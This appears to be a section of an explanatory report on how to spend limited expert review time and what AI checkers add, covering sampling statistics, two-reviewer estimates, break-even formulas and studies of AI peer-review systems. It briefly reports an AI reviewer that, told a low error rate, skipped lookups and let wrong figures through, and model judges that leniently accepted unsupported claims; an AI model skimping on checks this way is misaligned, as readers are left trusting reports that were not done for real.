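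## How to spend limited expert time, and what AI checkers add

A 3,000-word background section might contain about 300 claims, one for every ten words. The doctors in the study by Jung and colleagues took six minutes per claim. At that pace, an expert would need 30 hours to check them all, and several times as long if they first had to find the evidence. Most reviewers can therefore check only part of a text and must choose which part.

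### Random samples and risky claims

A random sample shows roughly how many claims in the whole text are wrong. If a share q of the claims is wrong, the chance that n random claims include no error is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 claims without an error, which take six hours to check, the limit is 4.9%. (Because 60 claims are a fifth of this text, the exact limit is slightly lower, at 13 wrong claims out of 300.)

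This assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If a reviewer catches only 60%, which is within the range estimated for DeepFact's specialists working alone, the 4.9% limit applies only to errors this reviewer would notice. The limit for all errors is 4.9 ÷ 0.6, or about 8%, so the text could still contain 24 wrong claims even if the sample looks clean.

Reviewers also reject some true claims, which pushes the estimate the other way. A standard correction handles both problems:

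true error rate = (share rejected − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a reviewer rejects 6 of 60 claims, and is known to catch 60% of false claims and wrongly reject 5% of true ones. The estimated share of false claims is then (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05), or about 9%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to a model that judged whether two review comments made the same point.

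Reviewers who check a random sample of claims spend much of their time on ones that hardly matter. They can instead pick claims that are likely to be wrong or would do harm if they were, such as figures, comparisons and statements the main argument depends on. They will find serious errors faster this way, but the error rate in their sample will be higher than in the whole text.

To correct for this, reviewers also need to sample some ordinary claims. Suppose 60 of the 300 claims are risky. A reviewer checks 40 of these and finds 10 errors, then checks 20 of the 240 ordinary claims and finds 1. The raw error rate is 11 in 60, or 18%. Scaling up each group separately gives 10 × 60 ÷ 40 = 15 errors among the risky claims and 1 × 240 ÷ 20 = 12 among the ordinary ones, for a total of 27, or 9% of all claims. A random sample of 60 would have contained only about five errors. However, almost half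 of the estimate depends on the one error found among the ordinary claims, and without it the total would have been 15.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

If two people review a text separately, their lists of errors also give an estimate of how many errors neither of them found. The mathematician George Pólya proposed the method in 1975, and Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, gives a proof for it. Suppose the text has e errors, and the reviewers find shares p and q of them. Their lists then contain about a = pe and b = qe errors. If they find errors independently, about c = pqe errors are on both lists, so

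e ≈ a × b ÷ c

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the errors the first one found, so the second reviewer's 15 are probably about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 30. The reviewers have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. With numbers this small, the estimate has a standard error of about 3.4, so even with independent reviewers the total could plausibly be anything from 25 to 36.

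*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that software engineers use the same approach to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, and that false entries inflate the estimate. If 5 of the first reviewer's 20 errors are false, the estimate should be 15 × 15 ÷ 10, or about 23, instead of 30. Someone should therefore confirm the errors before using the formula.

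Shared blind spots have the opposite effect. Suppose the text has 50 errors, but neither reviewer knows enough to notice 20 of them. The two lists would be the same as before, and the formula would still give an estimate of 5 remaining errors when the true number is 25.

An experiment with AI reviewers shows how large this problem can be. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. The model that had written the texts reviewed them, and so did a different model. Together they found 85 of the errors, including 35 that both found. The formula would give a total of at most 103 errors, however the other 50 were split between the two models. That would leave at most 18 errors unfound, when the true number was 65.

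A mixed pair of reviews, one from each model, found 57% of the errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining two models. The two-reviewer estimate is best treated as a minimum, whether the reviewers are people or models.

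### When checking is worth the time

Whether an error is worth looking for depends on how much time it would take up later if missed. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a break-even error rate for checking a draft. Suppose the draft contains an important error with probability q. If it does, a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find the error and R minutes to repair it. An error that nobody finds takes up c minutes later.

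In the first minute of checking, the chance of finding an error is about q ÷ κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The minute is therefore worth spending if q × (c − R) ÷ κ is greater than 1, which gives the break-even rate:

q = κ ÷ (c − R)

If an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, but causes a loss of 600 minutes if it gets through, the break-even rate is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. A draft with a 10% chance of an error should be checked for about 12 minutes, which reduces the chance that an error gets through to 0.85%. Drafts from a more accurate model would need less checking, but 0.85% of them would still contain an error afterward, unless the model's own error rate was below that. The calculation assumes at most one important error per draft and no false alarms.

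The same reasoning works for a single claim. A check that takes t minutes and catches a share d of errors is worth doing when the error rate q is above t ÷ (d × (c − R)), where c is the time an uncaught error would waste and R is the repair time, both in minutes. For a six-minute check that catches 60% of errors, with 10 minutes for a repair, the break-even rate is 1.7% if an error would waste ten hours and 20% if it would waste one hour. A safety limit is therefore worth checking even in a fairly reliable text where a founding date may not be.

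Reviewers rarely know the error rate, q, in advance. To show with 95% confidence that q is below the break-even rate, they need about 3 ÷ (break-even rate) checks without finding an error. For a break-even rate of 0.85%, that is 352 drafts. After sixty claims with no errors found, reviewers can justify stopping only if the break-even rate is above 5%, or above 8% if they catch 60% of errors.

Too much trust does more harm than too little. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value loses up to a net 33.5 minutes per draft, while one who believes it is ten times the true value loses 7. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on financial summaries with nine figures each. When told the true error rate, 30%, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 summaries, and 22.5% of the summaries went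 out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. The prompt spelled out the losses involved, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would behave.

### What AI checkers find

AI checkers can read a whole paper for less than a dollar. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text, and eleven AI systems then reviewed the papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. Together, the systems found 93.

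All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader would ask whether they had left any out.

The 71% figure depends on how difficult the planted errors were. The models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so he replaced it with a harder one. He also checked only some of the errors and matches by hand. Other studies found similar rates. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which covered eight fields, the best system found 71.6% of planted errors. In *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), a checker based on GPT-5 found 60% of 90 errors planted in machine learning papers.

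Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, show how much detection depends on the type of error. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers from 2026. Citation errors misreported a cited work, and general errors included typos and contradictions between sections. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that three of the twelve systems each found. Two of them, GPT-5.5 and the coding agent Claude Code, used the same long instructions. The team built the third, Skepthical, which always opens the cited papers and uses software to check mathematics and numbers.

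| Field and system | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, Skepthical | 47 | 80 | 74 | 82 | 71 |
| Astrophysics, GPT-5.5 | 18 | 80 | 76 | 73 | 61 |
| Astrophysics, Claude Code | 27 | 91 | 71 | 56 | 61 |
| Machine learning, Skepthical | 53 | 91 | 78 | 84 | 77 |
| Machine learning, GPT-5.5 | 58 | 91 | 91 | 84 | 81 |
| Machine learning, Claude Code | 60 | 87 | 71 | 76 | 73 |

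Citation errors were the hardest type to find in both fields, especially in astrophysics, where Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. The models seem to have relied on what they remembered of the literature, which worked better in machine learning. Three models without tools found 17% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. Some of the machine learning errors were easier to spot without the source, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, but the team estimates that this explains only about a quarter of the difference. Topics with little training text would probably be even harder, so an AI checker should have to open every source on a niche topic.

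Skepthical still missed about half of the citation errors, mainly because it never selected the claims containing them for checking. Its instructions were to check key statements, so it had to choose which ones were key. A reviewer can avoid this by giving the checker a complete list of claims.

Instructions also made a large difference. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Code found 29% of the astrophysics errors, less than half as many as with the long instructions. A 471-word prompt that named the four types of error produced most of this improvement, but in astrophysics it also raised the share of false alarms from 7% to 17%.

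### False alarms and lenient judges

Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that found the most errors also tended to write the most comments. GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments on the ten papers to find its 71 errors. All eleven systems together wrote 3,641, or 364 per paper, including duplicates. Some of these comments probably point out real flaws in the original papers, but an expert would have to read them all to find out. Combining many systems therefore takes a lot of expert time, even though the computing is cheap.

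Estimates of the false-alarm rate depend partly on who judges the comments. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the systems on papers without planted errors and had models and software judge the comments. For most systems, fewer than 10% were clearly false. But among comments on mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers.

False alarms were somewhat more common in other studies. Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 errors that their system had reported in published papers and confirmed 263, so 17% were false alarms. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. They judged 82% to 86% of the criticisms from three AI reviewers correct, compared with 92% of those from the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% of those from the weakest.

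A model cannot reliably filter out the false alarms either. Song, Yan and colleagues (*PremiseCheck*, 2026) collected 9,267 review comments and had GPT-5.5 estimate how likely each was to be right about the paper under review. Given one comment with a factual error and one without, the model rated the faulty one lower only 63% to 68% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Models can also be too generous when they judge whether a source supports a claim. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared a model judge with 15 researchers on 80 claims from AI-written reports. The model and the researchers agreed 69% of the time on whether the cited passages fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, or about a quarter of all claims, the model accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Some claims were hard to understand, and agreement rose to 75% without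 those from the system that caused most of the confusion.

The automatic scorer VeriScore, by contrast, was too strict, so a review team should compare its AI checker's verdicts with an expert's on a sample of claims before relying on the checker.

AI and human reviewers also notice different problems, which is a good reason to use both. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the three AI reviewers together raised 46% of the criticisms that human reviewers had made. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. Among pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper, 21% matched when both reviewers were AI systems and 3% when both were human, so a second or third AI reviewer adds less variety than another person would.

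### A review plan for a 3,000-word section

The following plan is for a technical background section with 300 claims, where the expert can open each source directly and needs six minutes per claim. The hours are estimates, and nobody has tested the plan as a whole.

| Step | Expert hours | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Check all references automatically | 1 | Tested on real papers |
| Have two AI models screen every claim | 0 | Tested on planted errors, but not with a complete list of claims |
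| Audit 60 disputed or high-risk claims | 6 | Audit of disputes tested; selection by risk inferred |
| Check a random 60 of the other 240 claims | 6 | Standard statistics; the reviewer's detection rate is an assumption |
| Search for omissions | 4 | Inferred |
| Record all verdicts | 1 | Inferred |

This comes to 18 hours instead of 30. The saving comes from the 180 claims that only the AI models check.

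Software looks up every cited work and any retraction notices. A person then checks the entries the software could not find, because many of them will be real.

**AI screening.** Software splits the text into a numbered list of claims, and a person skims the list for gaps. Two models from different developers then judge every claim. Each model must open the cited source and copy the passage that supports or contradicts the claim. A claim counts as disputed if either model rejects it or cannot find such a passage.

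**Audit.** The expert judges each disputed claim before seeing the models' verdicts, then compares the evidence. The expert checks high-risk claims the same way, even if both models accepted them, because model judges can be too lenient. If there are more than 60 of these claims, the break-even formula for single claims can help the expert decide which to check first.

**Random sample.** The expert checks 60 claims drawn at random from the 240 outside the audit, again judging each one before seeing any AI verdict. If the expert judges all 60 correct but catches only 60% of errors, up to 8% of the 240, or about 19 claims, could still be wrong. Adding seeded false claims would replace the assumed 60% with a measured rate. Ten would give only a rough estimate, because catching six of ten is compatible with a true detection rate between 26% and 88%.

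**Omissions.** Someone who knows the field, and preferably has not read the draft, lists the main findings, opposing results and standard works the section should cover. They also search for studies under alternative terms, then compare the results with the draft. AI search can help, but all the systems in Litvak's test missed some of the same omissions, which is a reason not to leave this step to models.

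*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared nine sets of results from people and models screening records for a literature review. Together, the sets contained 316 relevant records. Seven of these each appeared in only one set, always one produced by people. The study could not count relevant records that every method missed, and this search for omissions has the same limitation.

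The record for each claim contains the source passage, both AI verdicts, the expert's verdicts before and after seeing the AI ones, and the time taken. These records show how often the expert and the models disagree and which of them is usually right. For the random sample, they also provide two separate lists of errors for the two-reviewer formula, one from the expert and one from the models.

The results of the random sample help show whether the remaining 180 claims are worth checking. Suppose the expert finds 3 errors in the 60 sampled claims. The error rate is then 5%, or about 8.3% after allowing for missed errors, so about 15 of the 180 are probably wrong. Checking them would take 18 hours and catch about nine errors, or one every two hours. This is worth doing if an error that reached readers would take up at least two hours more of people's time than repairing it now.
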